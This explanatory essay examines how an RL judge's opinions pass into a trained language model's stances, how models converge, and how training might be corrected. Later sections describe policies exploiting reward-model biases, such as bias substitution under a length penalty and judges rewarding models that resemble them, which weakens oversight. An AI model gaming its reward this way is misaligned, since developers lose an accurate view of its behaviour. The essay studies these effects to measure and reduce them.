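In this example, the model's stance shifts by 3 points even when the reward contains no opinion, so those points come from the training itself or from better arithmetic. Training with the neutral judge adds another 3, perhaps because the starting model writes better arguments for the charge and the judge rewards good arguments. The first judge produces a shift 16 points larger than the neutral judge's, which is the best estimate of how far its opinion moved the model. The shift from the judge told to oppose the charge is also larger than the neutral judge's, by 8 points, which confirms that the instructions failed to reverse its preference.

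Averaging the two opposed judges' scores would still give a reward that favours the charge, by about 0.07, because the average cancels the part of their opinions that differs and keeps the part they share. A policy trained on this reward would end near 58%, and an auditor who took that for the neutral result would underestimate the effect of the first judge's opinion by about 12 points.

The program that gives the opinion-free reward responds to far fewer qualities of an answer than a judge does, so it may score most answers equally and barely change the policy. A stable stance would then show little, so the auditor should check that this copy moved about as far from the starting model as the others did, measured by KL divergence, and train it for longer if it did not.

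### Does the measured gap predict the shift?

The policy's stance on a single topic can move towards the judge's side by chance or for some unrelated reason. The theory predicts that, across topics, the larger the judge's gap, the further the stance should move in the direction of that gap. An auditor who measured Δ for each topic before training can test this by plotting the shift in the policy's log-odds against Δ. If training has run to completion, the slope should be about 1/τ, which is 10 at τ = 0.1. An unfinished run should give a smaller but still positive slope.

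The line should pass through the origin, because the choice of which side to call "support" is arbitrary. If the auditor relabels a topic about "banning cars" as one about "allowing cars", both its gap and its shift change sign. This can change an ordinary correlation but not the slope of a line through the origin. Topics on which the judge has no gap serve as controls, since any shift on them must have another cause.

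With only 11 topics, the test is weak. The correlation, computed around zero, has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.31 for 40 topics. Error in the measured gaps also flattens the fitted line. In the earlier example, 100 pairs of memos gave each measurement a standard error of 0.08. With that error, if the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 across topics, the expected slope falls to about 61% of its true value.

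The policy's stance on some topics may also shift in a way that matches the judge's gaps without being caused by them. If the judge and the policy are built on the same base model, both could lean towards the same side on the same topics, and training might strengthen the policy's majority view even under a judge that scored both sides equally. To remove this effect, the auditor can subtract the shift under the neutral judge from the shift under the first judge on each topic, and plot the result against the difference between the two judges' gaps.

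If the points still show no slope, the auditor should estimate how large a slope the run could have produced. With 50 prompts and an evenly divided policy, the measured shift in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.2. At τ = 0.1, gaps with a standard deviation of 0.10 should eventually produce shifts with a standard deviation of 1.0, which would be easy to see. If the run stopped a tenth of the way there, the shifts would be only about 0.1, half the standard error, and the plot could fail to show the judge's influence.

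## Narrowing of opinion within one model and across models

A before-and-after comparison shows which way a model's stances moved, but it can miss a loss of variety. Suppose the city asks one assistant about the congestion charge five times, hoping to hear several sides of the case, and it recommends the charge every time. Four assistants from other companies then recommend it too. An auditor needs separate measures for repetition within a model and agreement across models, because a model can repeat itself without agreeing with others, and models can agree on average while each still gives a range of views.

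### Entropy and distance

Repetition within a model shows up in the entropy of its stance distribution,

H = −Σ *p* · log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the shares *p* of supporting, neutral and opposing answers. Entropy is zero if the model always takes the same stance and 1.58 bits if it takes each stance a third of the time. The *effective number* of stances, 2 to the power H, is easier to read: a model that splits its answers evenly between two stances scores 2.

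A simple way to measure agreement between two models is to take half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares for each stance. This distance is 0 if both models take each stance at the same rate and 1 if they have no stance in common. The table applies both measures to two invented models, before training and in three possible outcomes after it. Shares are percentages for support, neutral and oppose.

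| | Model A | Model B | Effective stances per model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 / 20 / 30 | 30 / 20 / 50 | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| Both narrow to support | 90 / 5 / 5 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| They narrow to opposite sides | 90 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| They converge without narrowing | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 | 2.9 | 0 |

If two models narrow to opposite sides of a question, each will almost never give its minority view, but a city that consults both will find more disagreement between them than before.

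Small samples distort both measures. With five answers from a model that is evenly split between two stances, the measured entropy averages 0.83 bits instead of 1, and two identical models of this kind would appear 0.25 apart on average. The auditor should also compute entropy separately for each question. A model that always supports half the proposals and always opposes the rest never varies its stance on any question, but pooling its answers would give a full bit of entropy.

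### From a 51% preference to a single answer

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of labellers prefer one answer, 49% prefer another, and the reward model matches this split exactly. Without a KL penalty, the policy learns to give the majority's answer every time, since it gets no reward for variety. With a penalty, it still gives the minority's answer some of the time. If it starts out giving both answers equally often, it ends up giving the majority's answer 60% of the time when the penalty's weight, τ, is 0.1, and 98% of the time when τ is 0.01.

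*Preference collapse* is the extreme case, in which the policy almost entirely ignores the minority's preference. The concept implies comparing how often a policy gives an answer with the share of labellers who prefer it. By this standard, a policy can be too one-sided even when the judge's scores accurately reflect how labellers are split, because training can make the policy favour the majority's answer more heavily than labellers do. The starting model can also cause this. At τ = 1, a policy that already gives the majority's answer 90% of the time stays at about 90%, although only 51% of labellers prefer that answer, because the penalty preserves the starting model's leaning.

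Whether an assistant should express opinions in the same proportions as the public is a separate question. A user with one decision to make may want the best-supported answer each time. The loss of variety is easier to see across a population, where thousands of users on both sides of a question all receive the same advice.

### Surveys of base and aligned models

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with those in American opinion polls. According to Xiao and colleagues, that study found that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

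*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares three models, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families, before and after post-training. The study put policy questions from a large American election survey to the base and tuned versions of each model, and placed the answers on a scale where people who call themselves strong Democrats average −3.06. On the 2022 questions, the base models lay more than two points apart, with two of them near the centre. After tuning, all three had moved left and clustered around −2.75.

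A base model that answers at random would also land near the centre, which could exaggerate the shift. The researchers excluded a fourth family because its base model always chose whichever option came first. The other three base models kept the same usual answer at least 85% of the time when the options were swapped, so random answering is unlikely to explain much of the shift. But the comparison treats all of post-training as one step, so it cannot show how much of the shift came from a judge.

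Tuning also made the models' positions more consistent across questions. The researchers scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then took the variance. The median voter's variance was 0.79, or about 73% of answers on one side. Deployed models averaged 0.60, or about 82% on one side, which is close to the variance for strong partisans. The base models were at least as mixed as the median voter. Because this narrowing is across questions, a model could show it while its entropy on each question stayed the same.

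For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model. On prompts about contested values, the reasoning version's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's. Yet, judged by a classifier that detects contradictions, they still tended to contradict one another, while the ordinary assistant version's answers no longer did. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of stances or incoherence. Either way, an auditor cannot infer from similar wording and themes that a model has settled on one stance.

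How much answers narrow also depends on the model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared ten answers to each of 200 questions. All ten meant the same thing on 28.5% of questions for a tuned Qwen model, but on only 1.0% for both its base version and a tuned Mistral model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found a more general loss, with base models matching human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison.

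### How alike are different models?

The best-known evidence of agreement across models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. It compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

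Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and vocabulary. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. In that study, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded the threshold two to three times as often. Some convergence remains, but much less than a comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

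Embeddings measure opinions poorly. The two congestion memos described earlier share nearly all their content and would probably score as nearly identical. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that the choice of measure can reverse a trend. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models from five families fell by 10%, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content showed the models moving 9.6% further apart. Individual models, however, became more repetitive on most of the 25 measures.

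*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree, a tool or a fruit. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, while 31% of people in an older survey named it first. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer got 75% of the models' votes, with one vote per model, and 34% of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The people were American students surveyed in about 2004, who were not a very diverse group.

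Language models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. A tempting wrong option would also raise the figure, which is why *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that excess agreement always depends on the chosen baseline and on the questions and models included.

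Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy with an index,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They then had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. A judge used in training might therefore reward resemblance to itself in general, beyond any particular opinion. The index itself needs questions with right answers, so an auditor cannot apply it directly to the congestion charge.

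Some reported correlations overstate how much models agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or opinion.

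### Fifteen justices and 32 models

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the political positions of language models with those of US Supreme Court justices. They told models to act as a justice and choose a side in 1,749 cases decided between 2006 and 2026, then used the votes to place models and justices on one scale. Their chart shows 15 justices and 32 models, omitting models that answered "Neither" in more than half the cases. No model is at the conservative end, where Scalia, Thomas and Alito are, and every model is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy.

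The most liberal models are to the left of Justice Jackson, and several others are near the centre. Most agree about equally often with justices appointed by either party, largely because many cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous rulings. The models' positions differed in the researchers' other tests. When the models voted as members of Congress, they covered nearly the whole interval between the parties on the main dimension. On the voter survey, every model fell on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the Congress test and among the most liberal on the survey. The range of models tested does lack a conservative end, but a model's exact position depends heavily on the role and the questions.

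### Is a shared judge the cause?

Developers seldom disclose their judges, so nobody can count how many assistants learned from the same one. But reward models tend to favour the same groups of people, so several judges could have much the same effect as a single shared one.

Training on a shared judge can narrow or widen the gap between two models, because equal rises in log-odds can change two policies' shares by very different amounts. With the 55% judge at τ = 0.1, policies that start at 60% and 30% support end at 92% and 76%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 to 16 percentage points. Policies that start at 10% and 2% end at 45% and 13%, so the gap grows from 8 to 32 points. Policies converge only when the rise in log-odds is large enough to bring both close to 100% support.

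Pretraining on similar text is the rival explanation with the best evidence, at least for harmless preferences. Parikh found that base models already rank the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, none of which contained the metaphors they tested. The model still came to favour one image for four of five subjects. Adding one example of the image it already preferred raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to adopt the comparison. Just starting the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help" led the Llama base model to call time a river in 87% of its answers, while the base models of OLMo and Qwen mostly called it a thief.

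Political positions look different, since the three base models in the election survey were spread out and converged only after tuning. Pretraining may supply the possible stances, but on this evidence it does not determine which one the models come to share. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the 38 statements of a German voting-advice tool. All seven leaned left, and larger models leaned further. The study found no effect of national origin, but its main comparison was between the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American S1, which was itself built on a Chinese Qwen model. The paper suggests that the training data may be responsible for the lean, but all seven models had also been post-trained, so the result cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

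Fine-tuning on other models' outputs could also spread a stance. Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. In one version, supervised fine-tuning on 2.3 million worked answers from just two teacher models removed 62% of the variety in meaning, and DPO removed only 4% more. In the version that learned from more sources, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Those figures measure variety within one model, but Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning also makes different models' answers more alike. For a larger OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% after fine-tuning, and only to 57% after DPO and reinforcement learning.

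Fortier and colleagues conclude from similar results that convergence precedes any reward signal, which is true of the reward in the model's own training. But the teacher models that wrote the fine-tuning answers had usually been through preference training themselves, so a model could pick up a judge's opinion from those answers, even though they look like ordinary examples.

If common safety norms were the cause, models should agree most on subjects that the norms cover, such as discrimination. The survey results fit this only loosely. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but between the two parties' strong supporters on immigration, gun control and taxes. A rule against harmful or hateful answers is more relevant to immigration than to government spending. However, the models were markedly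 liberal on the civil-rights dimension of the Congress test, which does fit the explanation.

There is also direct evidence that preference training narrows answers. Qiu and colleagues tracked two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, and they also converged on finer measures of content. Both pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they may share prompts and preference data as well as a judge. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of one model fail on the same questions. DPO raised the correlation of their errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller Tülu model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Copies of one model will fail together whenever its answers become less random,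 so this result concerns repetition within a model and does not show that different models converge.

None of these studies varied the judge while holding the rest fixed. Bhatia and colleagues did so with one-sided labels, and copies of the same starting model moved in opposite directions under DPO. A strong enough reward can therefore overcome shared pretraining and fine-tuning. To find out whether ordinary judges do so, researchers could take two starting models from different developers and train each under two judges with opposite stance gaps. If the judge matters more than pretraining and earlier fine-tuning, policies that share a judge will end up closer together than policies that share a starting model. No known study has run this experiment. The existing evidence suggests that many shared favourites come from pretraining, that fine-tuning is the largest step towards them, and that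 preference training adds to the agreement, but how much of the agreement is due to judges' opinions is unknown.

### Five advisers trained on one judge

Suppose five companies have trained their assistants on one judge's scores, and the city asks all five assistants whether the charge would cut traffic by at least 10%. All five say yes, and each is right on such questions 70% of the time. If the city started at even odds and treats the answers as independent, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and the five together raise the probability from 50% to 98.6%.

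Now suppose that each adviser repeats the judge's view 80% of the time and otherwise relies on its own analysis, and that the judge and the separate analyses are each right 70% of the time. The probability that all five advisers answer yes is then 51% if the true answer is yes and 14% if it is no. Their agreement therefore puts the odds of yes at 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. A single adviser would have given the city 70%, so the other four added eight percentage points, while the city believed they had added almost 29.

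A single dissent is also more informative than it appears. If four advisers say yes and one says no, the probability is 93% when the advisers are independent, but only 59% for these advisers, because the four that agree are probably repeating one opinion while the dissenter almost certainly did its own analysis.

Begin and colleagues summarise such cases with the effective number of independent forecasters,

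N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of advisers and ρ the correlation between their errors. In the example ρ is 0.64, so the five advisers are worth about 1.4. In their experiments, ten copies of one Llama model had a correlation of 0.70 and were also worth about 1.4. A simulated market in which the ten traded on their answers was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and increasing the number to 40 did not help. Across four model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten advisers worth about 2.2. Choosing different suppliers helps, but by much less than the number of suppliers suggests.

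Models can agree with one another while disagreeing with experts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that different models' ratings of classroom teaching correlated much more strongly with one another than with those of trained observers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent.

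The advisers' agreement on how to weigh the night-shift workers' loss against the bus passengers' gain doesn't make any claim more likely to be true. If all five learned from a judge that favours the passengers, they are repeating that judge's weighting, and the council may mistake this for a consensus among advisers who considered the matter separately.

Asking models for an alternative answer may not help much either. Parikh found that models which avoid the most common answer mostly choose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup. When 44 models had to name an *unusual* fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. A council that asks its five advisers for an alternative to the charge may get the same one from all five.

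## Reducing the echo during training

To correct an opinion echo, a developer has to decide what the policy's stances should have been, because every correction, even one that looks purely technical, pulls the policy towards some distribution of stances. The policy's advice to the city about its congestion charge would be quite different depending on which distribution the developer chose.

### Which stances should the policy have?

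The easiest target to measure is the starting model's rate of support. If that model supported the charge in 40 of 100 answers, the trained policy should too. This keeps the judge's opinion out, but it preserves a lean that nobody chose, which came from pretraining text and earlier fine-tuning. It also blocks justified changes, since a policy that has learned to multiply $5 by 40,000 correctly may be right to recommend the charge more often.

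A developer could instead aim for an even split, with 50 answers for the charge and 50 against. This looks balanced over many conversations, but a city official who asks once gets one side at random. For the small town with little congestion and no buses, half the answers would be bad advice. An even split is also wrong for settled facts. If 40,000 drivers a day each pay $5, the charge brings in $200,000 a day, and every answer should give that figure.

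Developers who train a model to match public opinion must choose which public to match. Support for the charge might be 35% among residents, 60% among bus passengers and 20% among the commuters who would pay it. None of these figures helps to predict how far traffic would fall. Phan and colleagues, whose method rewards the midpoint between left and right, concede that the midpoint on an issue is not always the consensus position. They suggest that developers might aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which a small group of randomly chosen people deliberate and recommend a policy.

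A neutral adviser would set out the expected effects and leave the council to weigh them. OpenAI asks for something like this in its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, which call for objectivity by default and no steering of users. Anthropic has gone further and rewarded neutrality in training. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, one trait it reinforces is answering so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is unattainable, because every political topic forces some kind of position and inaction is also a position, but that developers can usefully approximate it. Even a neutral adviser has to decide whether to mention the night-shift workers first or last, and it won't give a recommendation to an official who asks for one.

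Finally, a developer can choose a position and publish it. A constitution might give extra weight to people without alternatives, and the adviser would then oppose the charge unless it exempted the night-shift workers. Anthropic argues that publishing its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, though it concedes in the document that Claude may not always live up to it. Publishing a position lets people criticise it, but the position could still be wrong, and a few people at one company would be choosing it for every city that asks for advice.

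A developer can use different targets for different parts of an answer. They can require accuracy about traffic and revenue, and apply one of the other targets only where the answer weighs bus passengers against night-shift workers.

### Averaging over matched pairs

Matched pairs can correct a judge as well as measure it. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. In one of their methods, the reward model scores an answer to one prompt in a pair. A program then swaps the demographic words in the answer, the reward model scores the new version under the other prompt, and the policy trains on the average of the two scores.

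The method could be adapted to stances by having a second model rewrite each answer that takes a side so that it reaches the opposite recommendation from the same facts. In the earlier group of eight answers, the best supporting answer scored 7.4 and its opposing counterpart 7.0. Averaging the scores within each pair gives both of these answers 7.2 and changes their GRPO advantages from +1.81 and +0.49 to +1.4 each. Both answers in the weakest pair get an advantage of −1.0. The policy still learns to argue well, but it is no longer rewarded for taking the judge's side.

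The two neutral answers in that group need no rewrite, so the correction takes six rewrites and raises the number of scores from eight to fourteen. It also depends on the rewriter's skill, because reversing a recommendation takes a new argument, unlike swapping "he" for "she", which follows fixed rules. If the rewriter argues badly against the charge, the weak rewrites lower the average scores of supporting answers, and training pushes the policy towards opposition. Averaging also removes score differences that are deserved. In the small town, where the case for a charge is weak, the judge could no longer reward the policy for advising against one.

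A developer who trains a reward model could instead correct it once, before using it to train the policy. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from comparisons in which one answer is better. A model rewrites the worse answer to add a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards, and the researchers fine-tune the reward model to keep scoring the better answer higher. Here the added feature would be support for the charge. If every worse answer supported the charge, the reward model could learn to penalize support, so as many worse answers should oppose the charge as support it.

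*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) instead adds a term to the reward model's training that reduces the mutual information between its preferences and an unwanted attribute, so that the preferences reveal as little as possible about which answer has the attribute. Both methods target features that have little to do with quality, such as length, but a stance is harder to isolate because it is tied to the reasons for it. Christian and colleagues also found that some differences inherited from base models remained after training on 100,000 comparisons, so a small corrective dataset may not be enough.

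### A penalty that cancels the judge's preference

Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest change to the reward that stops a behaviour from becoming more common. For support of the charge, the corrected reward is *r* − λ for supporting answers and *r* for all others, with

λ = max{0, τ · log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}.

As before, *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/τ) over the starting model's supporting answers, and *m*₀ is the average over the rest. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of support by *m*₁/*m*₀, and the penalty divides them by the same number. Among all policies in which support does not rise, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty does not change the relative odds of any two supporting answers, so the policy still learns which arguments are better.

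For the judge that picks the supporting memo 55% of the time, *m*₁/*m*₀ is 7.4 at τ = 0.1, and the penalty is 0.1 × log 7.4, or 0.20. With this penalty, an evenly split policy stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%. The penalty equals the stance gap here because rewards on the two sides have the same spread.

When the two sides' rewards have different spreads, subtracting the gap in average rewards can overcorrect. In an earlier example, every supporting answer earned 1, while one opposing answer in twenty earned 4 and the rest earned 0. The gap in averages is 0.8, but at τ = 2 the formula gives a penalty of only 0.45. Subtracting 0.8 would turn an even split into 46% support. The theorem only guarantees that support won't rise, so at τ = 1 the formula gives no penalty and support falls to 42%. A developer who wants support to neither rise nor fall can remove the maximum with zero from the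 formula, which here gives supporting answers a bonus of 0.30.

The correction preserves the starting model's lean, so a model that supported the charge in 90% of its answers will still do so. The developer can use the same algebra to aim for a different share. Moving support from 40% to 50% means multiplying its odds by 1.5, so at τ = 0.1 the developer would lower the penalty by 0.1 × log 1.5, or about 0.04. The averages are hard to estimate because, at τ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.3 higher than another counts about twenty times as much, so a few top-scoring answers can determine the penalty.

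The penalty also needs a reliable stance detector. Suppose the detector misses one supporting answer in ten, perhaps because the support is only implied. With the 55% judge and an evenly split model, applying the formula to the detector's labels gives a penalty of about 0.15. After training, the detector still counts 45% of the answers as supporting, but the supporting answers it misses have grown from 5% of all answers to 23%, so true support has risen from 50% to 68%. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of exploitation and note that soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

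Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Because a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not carry over to new prompts, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average across prompts steady. A steady average can hide changes in individual opinions. If a judge favours congestion charges and opposes rent control, as in the earlier example, the two preferences could cancel, leaving a penalty of zero while the model's stances on both drift.

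### Penalising one opinion at a time

Penalizing one feature can lead the policy to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure after training | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
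|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have judged the correction a success. Without the length penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such a shift was predictable because penalising length discourages hedging.

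Penalising one opinion could similarly push a model towards related ones. If it loses reward for recommending the $5 charge, it could recommend a six-month trial of the charge or higher parking fees instead. If the judge scores praise for buses highly, the model could also write three paragraphs on faster buses and oppose the charge only in its last sentence. These are conjectures, since the experiment was about length, but they suggest grouping related proposals under one penalty and monitoring the ones left out.

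Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included the evidence needed to distinguish the two. In an opinion audit, a corrected judge may therefore score the matched memos equally, yet the policy trained on its scores may still acquire a slant. Lamparth and colleagues recommend taking at least two different starting models, optimising each against the corrected reward, if only by best-of-N sampling, and measuring features that the correction did not target.

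### A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop

Raising the KL coefficient τ reduces the echo without a stance detector or a list of topics. Increasing τ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the 55% judge's effect on an evenly split policy from 38 percentage points to five. But it also weakens the training signal for quality. If one answer scores 0.3 higher than another because it is better written, training multiplies its relative odds by 20 at τ = 0.1 and by only 1.35 at τ = 1. On the log-odds scale, a stronger penalty reduces the gain in quality and the echo by the same proportion.

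A real network can also spread a judge's leaning further than the formula predicts, even with a KL penalty. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a KL coefficient of 0.2. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama model answered correctly. One strict judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. When tested on new questions after 120 steps with this judge, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known.

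When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give, so it could still produce them. To confirm the cause, they used a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem. The judges' doubts were about facts, so this is not an opinion echo. But a judge's preference about a recognisable kind of proposal, such as new charges on drivers, might spread in the same way.

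Stopping training early works best when a developer can tell when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the scores of several evaluators became more accurate at school mathematics and later less accurate, while its reward kept rising. A developer with the correct answers could stop at the peak in accuracy. Opinions about the congestion charge have no such peak, and the judge's preference affects the policy from the first update. The developer can only set a limit beforehand, such as a five-point change in support on held-out questions, and accept whatever quality the policy has when it reaches that limit. If there are several rounds of training, the limit should apply to the total change from the model used at the start of the first round.

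### Panels of judges

Replacing a single judge with a panel removes only the opinions that the panel's members do not share. If the reward is the average of the members' scores, the panel's stance gap is the average of their gaps. Five judges with gaps of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 have an average gap of 0.20. At τ = 0.1, training on their average score moves an even split to 88%, the same as training on a single judge with a gap of 0.20. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general proof that training on an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that fits the biased average.

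Taking a majority vote among judges can strengthen the echo. If five judges each independently pick the supporting memo 55% of the time, the majority picks it 59% of the time. A reward model trained on these majority verdicts has a gap of 0.38 instead of 0.20, and the policy ends at 98% support. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority of independent voters who are each slightly better than chance is more reliable than any one of them. The same mathematics strengthens a slight preference that the voters share.

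Real judges' errors are far from independent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using an ensemble of reward models made the trained model exploit their errors less, but did not stop it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

Using judges from different suppliers does not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent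 judges would have achieved.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right on 91 to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so a developer who selects a panel for accuracy may get a less diverse one.

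Both studies used questions with reference answers, and neither trained a policy. But Yue and Vance trained two models on a panel's verdicts. A majority of the five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states. After training, one model refused to name 85% of the capitals it had known before, and the other refused to name 95%.

For opinions, a developer should choose judges by their measured stance gaps, since judges from different makers may still share a view. If one judge has a gap of +0.20 on the charge and another has a gap of −0.10, giving the second twice the weight of the first makes the weighted average zero. These weights work only for that question, because the same two judges may agree on rent control, and the panel would then pass on their shared preference in full.

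### Consistent treatment of opposed sides

Consistency training rewards a model for treating related prompts alike. It is better suited to reducing sycophancy and uneven help than to reducing opinion echo. An assistant that recommends the charge to both the shopkeeper and the cyclist is consistent, even if it learned that recommendation from its judge.

Phan and colleagues trained a model to help both political sides equally by rewarding it for both balanced framing and helpfulness. They combined the two because a model rewarded only for balance can hedge everything, and one rewarded only for helpfulness can adopt whatever slant the prompt invites. With both rewards, the model's helpfulness score on paired topics rose from 51.6% to 95.1%, and its score on Anthropic's even-handedness test rose from 82% to 98%. Telling models to be even-handed in a system prompt worked less well, because it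 improved balance but reduced helpfulness by about as much. The topics came from American and other Western politics, and each test was a single exchange.

Demir and colleagues show why ordinary training does not produce such consistency. In their experiments, reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the comparison does not capture differences between groups. To remedy this, they penalise half the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts in a pair.

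This could backfire if the judge has an opinion. If it scores speeches for the charge 0.4 higher than equally good speeches against it, the policy would have to write worse speeches for the charge or better ones against it to equalise the averages. Demir and colleagues reduce a similar problem for demographic pairs by swapping the relevant words and scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt, but no simple word swap turns a speech for the charge into an equally good speech against it.

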